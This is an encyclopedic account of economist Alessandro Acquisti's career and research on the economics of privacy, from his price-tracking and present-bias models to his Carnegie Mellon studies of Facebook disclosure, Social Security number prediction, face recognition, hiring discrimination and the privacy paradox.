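# Alessandro Acquisti: the career of a privacy economist

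## Education and first papers, to 2004

Alessandro Acquisti is an Italian economist who works on the economics of privacy, the study of what people, firms and society gain or lose when someone shares or protects personal data. He is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, which he joined in July 2025 after more than two decades at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

### Training and the turn to privacy

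Acquisti took his first degree, in economics and business, in Rome. His ExpertFile directory profile, *Alessandro Acquisti*, lists the institution only as the University of Rome, a name that several universities in the city share. In the 1990s he went to Trinity College Dublin, first on the European Union's Erasmus exchange program and then for an M.Litt. in economics. Until then he had worked as a classical music producer, label manager and composer. He told The Irish Times, in *Why technological privacy is an economic matter*, that Dublin had turned him toward an academic career. He also holds a master's degree in econometrics and mathematical economics from the London School of Economics.

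Acquisti finished his studies at the information school of the University of California, Berkeley, an interdisciplinary department where he earned a master's degree in 2001 and a PhD in 2003. The economist Hal Varian supervised his dissertation, which the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists as *Essays on privacy, anonymity, and tracking in computer-mediated economic transactions*.

Acquisti originally planned to work on the economics of artificial intelligence for his doctorate, but a Berkeley class on privacy and an increasingly commercial web changed his direction. NDTV's *Web privacy and how consumers let down their guard*, a syndicated New York Times profile from 2013, describes his growing concern about services that demanded real names and companies that tracked people to tailor advertisements to them. RePEc's *Alessandro Acquisti*, a list of his economics publications, includes a 2000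 paper with Hartmut Lehmann on job creation and job destruction in Russia. According to CFP2005's *Speakers*, the biographies for a 2005 conference, he also did research before joining Carnegie Mellon with the Internet Ecologies group at Xerox PARC, the company's laboratory in Palo Alto, and with the Human-Centered Computing Group at RIACS, a research institute at NASA's Ames center.

Like many people at Berkeley during the dotcom boom, he also helped to start a company. He and two fellow graduate students built a cryptographic tool that let people buy from online shops anonymously. The technology was good, he told The Irish Times, but the founders could not work out who would pay for it. Consumers said they wanted privacy, yet they willingly shared data with strangers and disliked paying for protection. The venture failed, and accounts of its date differ. The CFP2005 biography says he co-founded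 PGuardian Technologies, a provider of Internet privacy services, in 2000. NDTV dates the payment tool to 2002 and calls it his only business venture, so the tool may have come later than the company.

The privacy paradox is researchers' term for the reported gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Acquisti had encountered it in business before he tried to explain it as an economist. His slides for a talk called *Privacy, Economics, and Immediate Gratification* are subtitled "Why Protecting Privacy is Easy, But Selling It is Not" and list both Carnegie Mellon and PGuardian as his affiliations.

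### What economists had made of privacy

In *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, Acquisti (2024) began his history of the field with a group of Chicago scholars who wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before the web, and were generally hostile to the idea of privacy. The legal scholar Richard Posner identified privacy with the concealment of information, especially unflattering information. An employee who lacks diligence or loyalty has a reason to hide the fact and to invoke a right of privacy. The employer then knows less about the people it hires, and the labor market works less efficiently. By this reasoning, a privacy law mostly shifts wealth toward people with something to hide and leaves everyone else somewhat worse off. The economist George Stigler thought the new public interest in privacy was paradoxical, because he believed the average citizen had more of it than ever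 before.

Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, objected in 1980 that privacy meant autonomy within society, and that withholding information was only part of this. He wondered whether the Chicago pioneers had mistaken one part of the subject for the whole. Acquisti considers the dispute unresolved and illustrates its importance with the example of some patients with HIV, who refuse electronic medical records that would let clinics trace them. Their refusal can lead to deaths. Acquisti argues that these patients have too little privacy, because more of them would agree to share if they could trust that the records would serve only their treatment. An economist who equates privacy with concealment would conclude that they have too much.

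Economists largely dropped the subject until the web revived interest in it in the mid-1990s. Varian pointed out in 1996 that plenty of personal data had always been public in principle, but in paper files that few people would bother to consult. Digital copies made the data cheap to collect and pass on, so demand rose. He also observed that a shopper may want a shop to know her tastes, because it can then show her things she likes, but not her reservation price, the most she would pay, because it can then charge her exactly that. Posner's account fits this shopper poorly, because she is protecting her share of the gains from trade, not hiding a defect.

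### When a shop remembers its customers

Acquisti and Varian (2001) built a formal model of Varian's shopper in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* to study when a seller profits from basing today's price on what a customer did last time. In the simplest version, a single seller offers a good that costs nothing to supply. Each customer visits twice and wants at most one unit per visit. A fraction π of customers value a unit at v_H, and the rest value it at a lower amount, v_L. The seller recognizes returning visitors through a cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser, and can commit in advance to a pricing policy.

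Suppose 30 customers out of 100 would pay 10 and the other 70 would pay 4. A seller who charges everyone the same price should charge either 10 or 4. Over the two visits, a price of 10 brings in 600, all from the 30 customers willing to pay it, while a price of 4 brings in 800. In general, the better flat price earns the larger of 2πv_H and 2v_L per customer.

Now suppose the seller can track customers, and the customers are myopic, so each considers only the current price. The seller asks 10 on the first visit. On the second, it asks 10 again from those who bought, since they have shown that they are keen, and offers 4 to those who refused. Revenue is 600 from the keen customers and 280 from the others, and the total of 880 is more than either flat price would earn. Revenue per customer over the two visits is 2πv_H + (1 − π)v_L. This is always more than a flat high price earns, and it is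 more than a flat low price earns whenever π exceeds v_L/(2v_H − v_L), which is one quarter with these numbers.

The effect on everyone else depends on what the seller would have done without cookies. In the example, it would have charged everyone 4. Tracking earns it an extra 80 but costs the keen customers 360, and the others buy once instead of twice, so society is worse off. If there had been 50 keen customers, the seller without cookies would have charged 10 and sold only to them. Tracking would then lead the others to buy once, a net gain for society that would go entirely to the seller.

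The scheme fails if customers anticipate it. A keen customer can refuse on the first visit to pass for a reluctant one, then buy on the second visit at 4, which leaves her 6 better off. To persuade her to buy both times, the seller must leave her at least that much, so it can take no more than 14 from her for two units that she values at 20. Revenue falls to 700, with 420 from keen customers and 280 from reluctant ones, while a flat price of 4 would have earned 800. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Tracking earns πv_H + v_L per head, which is exactly halfway between the revenues from the two flat prices, so it can never earn more than the better of them.

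Acquisti and Varian called this result "somewhat disconcerting", since airlines, supermarkets and websites had spent many millions of dollars on systems for collecting customer histories. They looked for what the simple model had left out, including the possibility that some customers do not look ahead. The presence of these myopic customers helps the seller only if they are a large share of the population, more than five in six in the example. They need not be naive, because people who find it too much trouble to delete cookies behave the same way.

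They also found that tracking can be profitable, even when every customer looks ahead, if the seller uses what it learned on the first visit to make the second more valuable, through one-click ordering or personal recommendations. But the improvement must be worth more to the keen customers than to the others. If both groups value it equally, a flat price is again more profitable than tracking. Privacy tools also limit the order in which the seller can set prices. If customers can delete their cookies and appear to be new, the seller can't follow a low introductory price with a higher one for returning customers, so it has to charge the high price first.

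Competition does not bring back uniform prices. Rival sellers who offer such services charge newcomers less than cost and recover the money from customers who would lose the service if they left. Acquisti and Varian hypothesized that personal service makes customers less likely to leave for a lower price. As possible evidence, they cited an estimate that Amazon's customers were far less sensitive to price than those of Barnes & Noble's website. The rest of the paper, which appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2005, is theory.

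Customers who want to hide from such a seller need tools such as anonymous communication networks. Acquisti, Dingledine and Syverson (2003), in *On the Economics of Anonymity*, modeled people's incentives to use these networks and to run the computers that carry the traffic. Unlike encryption, which one person can apply to a message alone, these networks hide each user among the others and therefore need to attract many users.

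### Why people who care may still do nothing

Customers in the pricing model either understand the seller's policy or fail to notice it. The people who had declined to buy Acquisti's payment tool fitted neither description well, since they said they worried about privacy but still did not act. Under the principle of revealed preference, economists infer what people want from what they choose, and give less weight to what they say. By this reasoning, someone who hands over her data for a small discount must expect the harm to be even smaller. Posner had reasoned similarly, and saw no solid ground for doubting that individuals could judge what their own information was worth.

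Acquisti began looking for another interpretation while still at Berkeley, in a May 2003 workshop paper with his fellow student Jens Grossklags, *Losses, Gains, and Hyperbolic Discounting*. He presented the full model a year later, after moving to Carnegie Mellon, in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* (Acquisti 2004). The paper first set out what a fully rational person would have to weigh: the value of keeping a piece of information private, the chance of succeeding with a given technology, the value of the transaction and the cost of the technology. Nobody has most of those figures. A person can look up the rate of credit card fraud, but not the chance that data she releases today will lead to identity theft in five years. Even with every figure, she would struggle to do the calculation, because the pieces of information she gives away can combine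 into something more revealing than any one of them, and if she did manage it, she might still not act on the result.

The model concerns that last failure, and it comes from behavioral economics, which uses psychology to explain systematic departures from fully rational choice. In the ordinary economic account of patience, a person multiplies each future payoff by a discount factor δ, slightly below 1, for every period that she must wait. Her plans are then stable, because the passing of time does not change how she ranks two future dates. Present-biased discounting adds a second factor, β, also below 1, which applies to everything that does not happen now:

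value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the payoff now and u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs in later periods. When β equals 1 this is the ordinary account. When β is one half, anything that can wait counts for half as much as it would if it were happening today.

Suppose a person has a β of 0.5 and, for simplicity, a δ of 1. Learning to encrypt her email would take 5 units of effort on the day she does it and spare her a loss of 8 units later. Today the effort counts in full, at 5, but the later loss counts for only 4, so she puts it off. She intends to act tomorrow because, seen from today, tomorrow's effort counts for only 2.5 and the later loss for 4. When tomorrow comes, the effort counts for 5 again and she puts it off again, though her view of the risk hasn't changed. If a survey asked her whether she would protect her privacy at some future date, she would sincerely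 say yes.

Acquisti worked through a harder case, in which both the cost of protection and the danger grow with time. The figures are invented.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection now | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Expected loss next period without it | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| The same loss at half weight | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

A person without present bias protects herself at once, at a cost of 5. A naive person, who has the bias without knowing it, keeps putting off protection because later costs count only half, and she ends up facing the loss of 15. A sophisticated person has the same bias but can predict her own behavior. In period 2 she sees that if she waits, she will put things off again in period 3 and face the loss of 15. Even at half weight that is 7.5, more than the 6 that protection costs now, so she acts. In period 1 she foresees this, and because a cost of 6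 next period feels like 3, she waits. She therefore acts one period late, at a cost of 6 instead of 5. Acquisti saw a parallel in a 2001 experiment in which self-described privacy advocates gave up personal information for small rewards.

The bias also affects choices about immediate rewards. In another of his examples, a supermarket loyalty card gives a shopper a discount worth 2 when she joins, then costs her 1 in every later period because the shop uses her data to charge her more. Over four periods, a patient shopper joins in the third and gains 1 overall. A present-biased shopper counts later costs at only half their value, so joining now seems worth 2 minus 1.5, or 0.5, and joining in the third period seems worth the same. She joins now and loses 1 overall.

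People can therefore be sincerely concerned about privacy and still do nothing to protect it. This does not establish that present bias is the usual reason, since someone who privately expects a loss of only 3 will also decline to pay 5, and an observer sees the same inaction in both cases. Acquisti left open whether people ought to protect themselves more than they do, but he was firmer about policy. The people in his examples already know the risks, so telling them more would not change what they do, and he doubted that industry self-regulation would work even with perfectly informed customers. He favored a mix of cheaper protective technology, public awareness and rules that place liability on the appropriate parties.

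He also proposed testing the idea by comparing how many people sign up for protection that brings immediate relief, such as a do-not-call list, with how many buy protection against distant harms, such as identity theft insurance. He wanted controlled experiments that followed people over time. Surveys could not settle the question, because the model predicts that the answers people give in advance will rarely match what they later do.

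## Carnegie Mellon: what strangers can learn from public data

Acquisti had moved to Carnegie Mellon by 2004 and stayed until 2025, working at Heinz College, the university's school of public policy and information systems. He was a tenured associate professor in 2012 and by 2015 a full professor, holding the PwC William W. Cooper chair in risk and regulatory innovation. He later became Trustees Professor. He co-directed the Center for Behavioral Decision Research and ran the PeeX lab, which studies privacy choices through experiments. According to his MIT Sloan biography, he also chaired the Institutional Review Board, which reviews the ethics of research on people, and was founding faculty director of the Digital Transformation and Innovation Center, which the accounting firm PwC sponsored. Wombat Security Technologies, a startup that Proofpoint later bought, sold security training tools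 that he had developed at the university. In 2008 he and the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Ross Anderson began a workshop on security and human behavior.

On October 13, 2011, Acquisti testified at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing *Understanding Consumer Attitudes About Privacy* (2011). He told the members what it would cost if everyone read the privacy policies they agree to. Next TV's *Bono Mack* reported that he valued the lost time at about two-thirds of a trillion dollars. The estimate challenges notice and consent, the rule that a firm may use personal data if it discloses the use and the person agrees. On July 18, 2012, he testified before a Senate subcommittee and submitted written testimony, *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2012).

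His honors include the PET Award for research in privacy-enhancing technologies, IBM's Best Academic Privacy Faculty Award and the IEEE Cybersecurity Award for Innovation. In 2015 the Carnegie Corporation of New York chose him for its first class of Andrew Carnegie Fellows. His project was on how the data economy affects welfare and who gains or loses from it.

### Facebook on one campus

About a decade after Varian wrote about public records moving from paper to computers, students were typing similar facts about themselves into Facebook, a searchable website then open only to people with a college email address. In June 2005 Acquisti and Ralph Gross, a face recognition specialist at Carnegie Mellon, downloaded 4,540 profiles, almost all of those in the university's network.

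In *Information Revelation and Privacy in Online Social Networks*, Gross and Acquisti (2005) found that 91% of the profiles had a picture, 88% a birth date, 51% a current address and 40% a phone number. They checked a random sample of 100 profiles by hand and judged that 89 gave a real full name. In a sample of 100 pictures, 61 were clear enough to identify the person.

The site let members control in detail who could find and read their profiles, but by default any member at any college could find a student, and anyone at the same college could read the full profile. The researchers opened accounts at several institutions and compared what they could see from each. Only 1.2% of the students had limited searches to their own university, and only three people had restricted who could read their profile.

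Requiring a university email address offered little protection, since anyone who briefly controlled one could join. The researchers counted 860 profiles that listed both a home address and at least two current classes, enough for a stalker to work out where the student would be for much of the day. Another danger was re-identification, which means attaching a name to an anonymous record or photograph. For 1,676 students, the combination of birth date and sex was unique within the network. Someone who also knew a student's ZIP code might use all three details to find the student's record in hospital data with the names removed.

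The data could not show why students left the settings alone. Gross and Acquisti described the students as "quite oblivious, unconcerned, or just pragmatic". They suggested several possible reasons, including peer pressure, trust in the site, default settings and the short-sighted weighing of risks that Acquisti had modeled a year earlier.

Students did become more guarded. In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 of these early members from 2005 to 2011. Once a year they recorded what each profile showed to a member of the Carnegie Mellon network who had no friends there. The table gives the share of the panel that showed each item to such a stranger.

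| Profile item | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political views | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favorite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |

Public disclosure of every item in the table fell steeply until 2009. It then kept falling for birth dates and political views, but rose again for high schools, hometowns and musical tastes. The researchers traced the difference to two changes Facebook made between their 2009 and 2010 snapshots. In December 2009 it introduced a new privacy interface, which treated some information as public without making this clear. In April 2010 it began turning hometowns, schools and interests from plain text into links to pages, which were public by default. The screen introducing the links had buttons for "Link All" and "Ask Me Later",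 but none for refusing. Members could also choose pages one by one, through an option in smaller type.

The evidence rests on timing, without a control group, but the pattern is hard to explain by a change in members' attitudes. If they had become more relaxed about privacy, birth dates should have reappeared too, but the rebound matched the kinds of information that Facebook had converted. Graduation does not explain the earlier decline either, since over 98% of the panel still belonged to the university's network in 2011. The study could not distinguish people who hid an item from people who deleted it, and its members were mostly undergraduates at one university who had joined Facebook early.

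Stutzman and colleagues also argued that members were sharing more with friends and less with strangers. Facebook had more than tripled the number of profile fields by 2012, and the company reported in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. Facebook received all of this information, outside apps received some of it, and advertisers could use it to choose their audiences. The panel had largely hidden their birth dates from strangers, yet an analysis of some 9,000 popular apps counted 138 million permissions for access to users' birthdays. This part of the argument relies on outside figures for Facebook as a whole, so it does not establish that the Carnegie Mellon panel behaved the same way.

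### Predicting Social Security numbers

The 2005 paper had briefly mentioned that the birth dates and hometowns on these profiles could also help a stranger estimate a Social Security number. The United States government created these numbers to track workers' earnings, but lenders and other businesses came to accept them as proof of identity, so identity thieves want them. In *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, Acquisti and Gross (2009) measured how closely a stranger could guess someone's number. This was inference from public data, which means working out a sensitive fact about a person from openly available facts.

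The first three digits of a Social Security number depended on the mailing address in the application, and each state had its own set. The next two followed a published order, and the Social Security Administration issued the last four in sequence. Anyone who knew where and when a person had applied could therefore narrow down the number. Starting in 1989, the agency expanded nationwide a program that combined the application with birth registration. The program was meant to prevent fraud, but it also made a person's date and state of birth a good guide to when and where the application had been made.

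The agency also published the Death Master File, a list of people who had died, with their numbers, birth dates and states of application. Businesses used it to catch impostors. When Acquisti and Gross sorted the list by state and birthday, they could see the order in which the agency had issued the numbers. The agency kept the same three-digit prefix for 9,999 numbers in a row, although outsiders had believed that it rotated through a state's prefixes with each new number. A living person therefore probably had a number close to those of people on the list who were born in the same state at about the same time.

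The researchers tested their method on more than half a million people in the file, each time leaving out the record they were trying to predict.

| Year of birth | First five digits right on one guess | All nine digits right within 100 guesses | All nine digits right within 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1988 | 7% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 1989–2003 | 44% | 0.9% | 8.5% |

A number that can be guessed within 1,000 tries is about as secure as a three-digit PIN. Accuracy was highest in small states, because the sequence advanced slowly where there were fewer births. The method found the first five digits for 90% of the Vermont records with 1995 birthdays, but for only 2% of the California records with 1980 birthdays.

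Everyone in that test was dead, so the researchers also took birth data from the public profiles of 621 living students. They checked their predictions against the university's enrollment records, using a procedure that showed them only the overall accuracy. They got the first five digits right on one guess for 6.3% of the students. Most of them came from populous states and were born before the 1989 program, so the result is close to the 7% for the older group in the main test. Acquisti and Gross estimated that if birth data had been available for everyone, a single guess would have yielded the first five digits for 26 million people born between 1989 and 2003.

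To use a narrow range of likely numbers for identity theft, a thief needs somewhere to test the guesses without being detected. The researchers calculated that automated credit applications could make this practical, but they did not attempt it. Their criticism of a common remedy was better supported. Legislators wanted public documents to hide the first five digits and leave the last four visible, but the first five were easier to predict. The researchers recommended assigning new numbers randomly and suggested that businesses reconsider whether to use the number to verify identity.

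The Social Security Administration played down the finding. In Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*, agency spokesman Mark Lassiter called the idea that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration" and said the agency was already developing a random system for unrelated reasons. The paper gives this some support, since it cites a 2007 agency proposal to randomize the first three digits. The agency changed the scheme in 2011, as an older Carnegie Mellon biography notes. The study came before the change but should not be credited with causing it. The new scheme did not protect people who already had a number.

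### Names for unknown faces

Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman investigated whether a stranger could look someone up using a photograph instead of a name. They presented three experiments at a security conference in 2011 and gave the details in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014). Each experiment measured something different, so the results do not combine into a single success rate.

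In one experiment, the researchers collected 5,818 profiles from a single city on a dating site whose members used pseudonyms. They also used a search engine, without logging in to Facebook, to find nearly 278,000 Facebook profiles of people who might live there. PittPatt, a commercial face recognition program, compared the two sets and picked the best Facebook match for each dating profile. This took about 15 hours and some 500 million comparisons.

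The researchers did not know who the dating site's members were, so human graders judged whether each pair of pictures showed the same person. At least two-thirds of the graders saw a match for 6.3% of the dating profiles, and a simple majority did for 10.5%, which is the basis for the claim that one member in ten was identifiable. The graders agreed only moderately at best, and some matches may have been lookalikes. The study may also have missed matches, because the researchers used only one Facebook photo per person and considered only the program's top choice. Many members of the dating site may not have been in the Facebook set.

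For the campus experiment, the researchers invited passersby in a college building to sit for three webcam pictures. A program compared the pictures of the 93 volunteers with about 353,000 faces from the college's Facebook network, taking less than three seconds per person. Three graders looked at the ten best matches for each volunteer, and all three agreed on a match for 31% of them. Almost half of the volunteers believed strangers could not see their main profile photo, although Facebook had made all such photos public in 2009. One man predicted his privacy settings would keep him from being found, but the program found him in a picture a friend had posted.

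The conditions were favorable because the volunteers faced the camera in good light and the search covered one college. A camera in the street would get worse pictures, and the search would have to cover a much larger population, in which more people resemble one another.

The last experiment began with people whom the program had correctly identified on campus. The researchers predicted their interests from their Facebook profiles, and applied the 2009 method to their birth dates and hometowns to predict their Social Security numbers. They invited 29 people to check the predictions, and 18 did so. On average, 3.7 of the five interests listed for each person were right. The first five digits of the Social Security number were right within two guesses for 17% of the respondents and within four guesses for 28%.

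Those percentages represent three people and five people, all of whom the program had already identified. They show that someone could get from a face to a name, a birth date and part of a government number, but they are weak evidence of how often this would work on a random passerby. Two random guesses would have succeeded 0.0028% of the time. The researchers also built a phone app that carried out all the steps and displayed a predicted name and number over the person's face. They demonstrated it but did not intend to release it.

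In his Senate testimony, Acquisti estimated that comparing one face with pictures of 280 million Americans would take more than four hours on the equipment he had used. He expected this limit to disappear as computers became faster and recognition more accurate. He said the same technology could find missing children and could name everyone at a peaceful protest. A face is unusually hard to protect, because a camera can capture it from a distance without consent and its owner cannot easily change it. He suggested that Congress consider consent requirements, "do-not-recognize-me" mechanisms and moratoriums on particular uses, and doubted that industry would strike the right balance by itself.

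### What employers do with a profile

None of these experiments tested whether anyone would act on the information found. Acquisti and Christina Fong, a social scientist at Carnegie Mellon, tested this on employers. American law restricts which traits employers may ask job applicants about or consider, but an applicant's social media profile may reveal those traits to anyone who searches for the applicant's name.

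In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2016) invented four job candidates and gave them social media profiles modeled on those of real people. One pair was a Muslim and a Christian, and the other was a gay man and a straight man. All four had the same professional background. Nothing in the résumé or cover letter indicated a candidate's religion or sexual orientation, so an employer could learn it only by looking online. The researchers applied for more than 4,000 jobs across the United States, sending one application to each employer, and counted the invitations to interview.

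Across the country, the gay and straight candidates did equally well. The Muslim candidate received 13% fewer invitations than the Christian one, but the difference was not statistically significant. But in counties with a high share of Republican voters, 6.3% of the Muslim candidate's applications led to an invitation, compared with 22.6% of the Christian candidate's. In Democratic counties the figures were 12.4% and 12.1%. The pattern held when the researchers grouped employers by state instead of county. In Republican areas, the Muslim candidate did worse than the gay and straight candidates, while the Christian candidate did better than them.

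The researchers randomly assigned candidates to employers, so a difference within one kind of area can be attributed to the profile. They could not randomly assign an area's politics, and something else about Republican counties might explain the larger gap there. Because the figures also include employers who never searched for the candidate, they measure the combined effect of searching and bias rather than the typical response of an employer who had seen the profile.

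Carnegie Mellon University announced in November 2013 that sharing personal information on social networks could lead to hiring discrimination. The abstract of the later published article reports no significant national difference for either pair of candidates, but significant bias against the Muslim candidate in Republican areas. In the 2016 draft, Acquisti and Fong wrote that discrimination through online searches might not yet be widespread, although it could strongly affect some employers' decisions.

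## The PeeX lab: how people value and share personal information

In 2004 Acquisti called for controlled experiments on why people who worry about privacy fail to protect it. His PeeX (Privacy Economics Experiments) lab specializes in them. A typical experiment presents the same decision to randomly chosen groups in slightly different ways and compares what the groups do. In his slides for the talk *Privacy Behavioral Economics and the Illusion of Control* (2010), Acquisti acknowledged that this method cannot show why any one person refuses to answer a question, or who is lying. Early results were often surprising, such as that promises of confidentiality made people disclose less, and that people gave more sensitive information to unprofessional websites than to professional ones.

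He collaborated most often in this work with George Loewenstein, a professor of economics and psychology at Carnegie Mellon, and Laura Brandimarte, who completed her doctorate at Heinz College in 2012. Acquisti chaired her dissertation committee, and Loewenstein was a member. She stayed at the college as a postdoctoral fellow from 2013 to 2015 and later joined the University of Arizona. Leslie John of Harvard Business School was another regular co-author.

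### Two gift cards

Economists can ask two questions to measure how much someone values her privacy. Willingness to accept is the least money she would take to give up protection she has. Willingness to pay is the most she would spend to get protection she lacks. Many earlier studies had measured only willingness to accept, and often found low values. *When 25 Cents is too much* (Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007) had measured both. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested whether people would decide differently when the two questions led to the same outcomes.

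Over three weekend days, research assistants stood at the entrances of two women's clothing stores in a Pittsburgh-area mall and offered shoppers a gift card for completing a short survey. The survey was a decoy, and the experiment began when the women came back for their reward. One card held $10, and the researchers promised not to link its purchases to the shopper's name. The other held $12, and they would link its purchases to her name. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other. The rest chose between the two after reading a sheet that described one card before the other.

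| Starting point | Women | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Received the anonymous $10 card | 71 | 52.1% |
| Free choice, $10 card described first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card described first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Received the trackable $12 card | 62 | 9.7% |

The study included 349 women. A fifth group chose between a trackable $10 card and an anonymous $12 card, and almost all of them took the anonymous one, so the shoppers evidently understood the offer.

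In standard theory, a woman should leave with the $10 card if she values anonymity at more than $2 and with the $12 card if she values it at less, whichever card she received first. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so the four percentages should have been about the same. Instead, women who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as women who started with the trackable one. The order in which the cards were described seemed to matter too, but that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

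This is why such data can't give a single price for privacy. A company could cite the last row to argue that nine in ten customers won't pay $2 for privacy, while a campaigner could cite the first row to argue that half of them won't sell it for $2. Free choice doesn't settle the matter, because it also produced two different results. Acquisti and his co-authors estimated average values of about $1.04 and $0.19 for the two groups that started with a card, but only by assuming that every woman valued anonymity at either $2 or nothing. The resulting ratio of about 5.5 is well above the average of 2.9 that an earlier review had found for ordinary private goods, but it is a rough illustration, because the choices show only whether each woman's value was above or below $2.

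The researchers attributed such gaps mainly to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The effort of switching can't explain the result, since both bins of cards were within reach. Women who chose the $10 card often said they did not want anyone to track them, and only one mentioned safety. The customers in Acquisti and Varian's pricing model, by contrast, value privacy only for the money it saves them. The study covered only women at one mall, who chose whether researchers could see their purchases, but in an earlier version of the paper Acquisti, John and Loewenstein also reported both effects in online experiments.

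### More control, more disclosure

Websites often respond to privacy complaints by giving users more settings. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein suspected that this could backfire by making users less careful, much as wearing a seat belt may make drivers less careful. Privacy settings govern the release of information, but the harm usually comes from what other people do with it afterward. Users who feel in control of the release may overlook the later use, over which they have little control.

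In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions for a planned campus networking site. The researchers told one group that they would publish every participant's profile, and the other that they would publish a random half of the profiles. The second group faced less exposure but had less control over whether its answers would appear. Its members answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

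Students might also have made less effort because fewer people would see their answers. The researchers checked this by counting words in the open-ended answers, which take more work, and found no significant difference between the groups. The gap was also widest for intrusive questions, as one would expect if the students were protecting themselves. But students may have distrusted the site because picking profiles by lottery seemed strange, and the experiment could not separate that distrust from a feeling of lost control.

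A second experiment, with 200 students, varied the audience as well. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty could see the site, but adding faculty made little difference when publication was certain. The paper calls that smaller difference barely significant, with a p-value of 0.052, but the printed test statistic of 0.864 implies a p-value of about 0.39. Either figure fits the researchers' view that certainty about publication had drawn students' attention away from who would read their answers.

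The third experiment gave people more control instead of less. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behavior such as stealing, lying and drug use, and planned to publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin. In one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. In another, students ticked a box to allow publication of all their answers. All of them ticked it, and they were about 25 percentage points more likely than the first group to give an answer for publication. When each question had its own box, the difference was 36 points. In a fourth group, the researchers also asked to publish each student's gender, age and country of birth, which could help someone identify the student. Everyone agreed, and they were no more guarded about the sensitive questions.

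Students in the first group could have kept any answer private by skipping the question, so the explicit boxes added little practical protection. Yet students who had the boxes reported less concern about privacy and disclosed more. Brandimarte and colleagues inferred poor judgment from the fact that students responded to a change in presentation but ignored a change in risk. They did not conclude that the students had disclosed too much, since there is no objective standard for the right amount.

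No outside team appears to have published a direct replication of either the gift card or the control experiments. The gift card paper supports its findings by citing a related 2002 study of how default settings affect privacy choices. FORRT's online record of replications lists one failed attempt to replicate that study and one with mixed results, under the entry *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*. The gift card effect was much larger than chance would explain, but it is less certain how far it extends beyond the one mall and small sums tested.

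### Two reviews

In a 2015 article in *Science*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein organized the broader behavioral evidence around uncertainty, context and malleability. People are often unsure what will happen to their data and how much they would mind, so they look for cues. As a result, the same person can be guarded in one setting and open in another, and others can influence what that person shares. Companies that profit from disclosure know more about these cues than their customers do, and can choose default settings or offer reassuring controls to encourage sharing.

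A year later, Acquisti and the economists Curtis Taylor and Liad Wagman surveyed the economic theory of privacy in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. They concluded that privacy protection can make individuals and society either better or worse off. The Chicago economists had emphasized the losses from concealment, but other models lead to the opposite conclusion. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz, for example, pointed out in 2006 that people may refuse an AIDS test if they cannot keep the result confidential. If they do, a rule that forces disclosure leaves everyone, including the patient, with less information.

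Information can also be worth more to the person who obtains it than to society. Suppose a trader pays to learn tomorrow's wheat price today. If no one changes how much wheat they grow or eat, her profit is another trader's loss, and society is worse off by what she spent to find out. Jack Hirshleifer made this argument about private information in general in 1971. Applied to personal data, it means that a company's willingness to pay for facts about its customers does not prove that collecting those facts benefits society.

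### Is there a privacy paradox?

If choices depend this much on presentation, people's willingness to give up data for small rewards is poor evidence that they don't care about privacy. Paul Rubin and Thomas Lenard had argued in 2002 that Americans place little value on privacy, and opponents of regulation cited these small rewards to support their case. In a 2017 paper, *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that participants in an experiment gave up personal information for very little. This fits the idea that demand for privacy is weak, but small inconveniences and irrelevant reassurances also changed participants' choices, which fits Acquisti's account just as well.

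The strongest evidence for the weak-demand view would be stable, consistent privacy choices. Lee and Weber (2023) investigated whether people's privacy choices are rational in *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, and Acquisti cites an earlier version as an attempt to show that they are. The gift card results don't rule this out for every decision, because someone can trade privacy for money consistently within one kind of choice and still respond differently when the starting point changes.

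The law professor Daniel Solove, who interviewed Acquisti for *The Economics of Privacy* (2026), rejects the paradox for another reason. In a 2021 article he called it a myth, arguing that deciding to hand over one piece of data is a judgment about risk in a particular setting. He considers that decision weak evidence of how much a person values privacy in general, so he sees no contradiction to explain. Acquisti thinks part of this disagreement is about words. Some scholars stop calling the gap between attitudes and behavior a paradox once they can explain it, while others keep the name because the gap remains.

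Acquisti argues that attitudes sometimes predict behavior and sometimes do not, so asking whether the privacy paradox exists in general makes little sense. Where there is a gap, he attributes much of it to people lacking information, misjudging delayed harms, as in his 2004 model, or having no practical alternative to a service. Other researchers' findings are broadly compatible. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, ran an online field experiment and traced the apparent inconsistency to uncertainty about risk. Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, found that consumers still have strong expectations of privacy after they disclose information.

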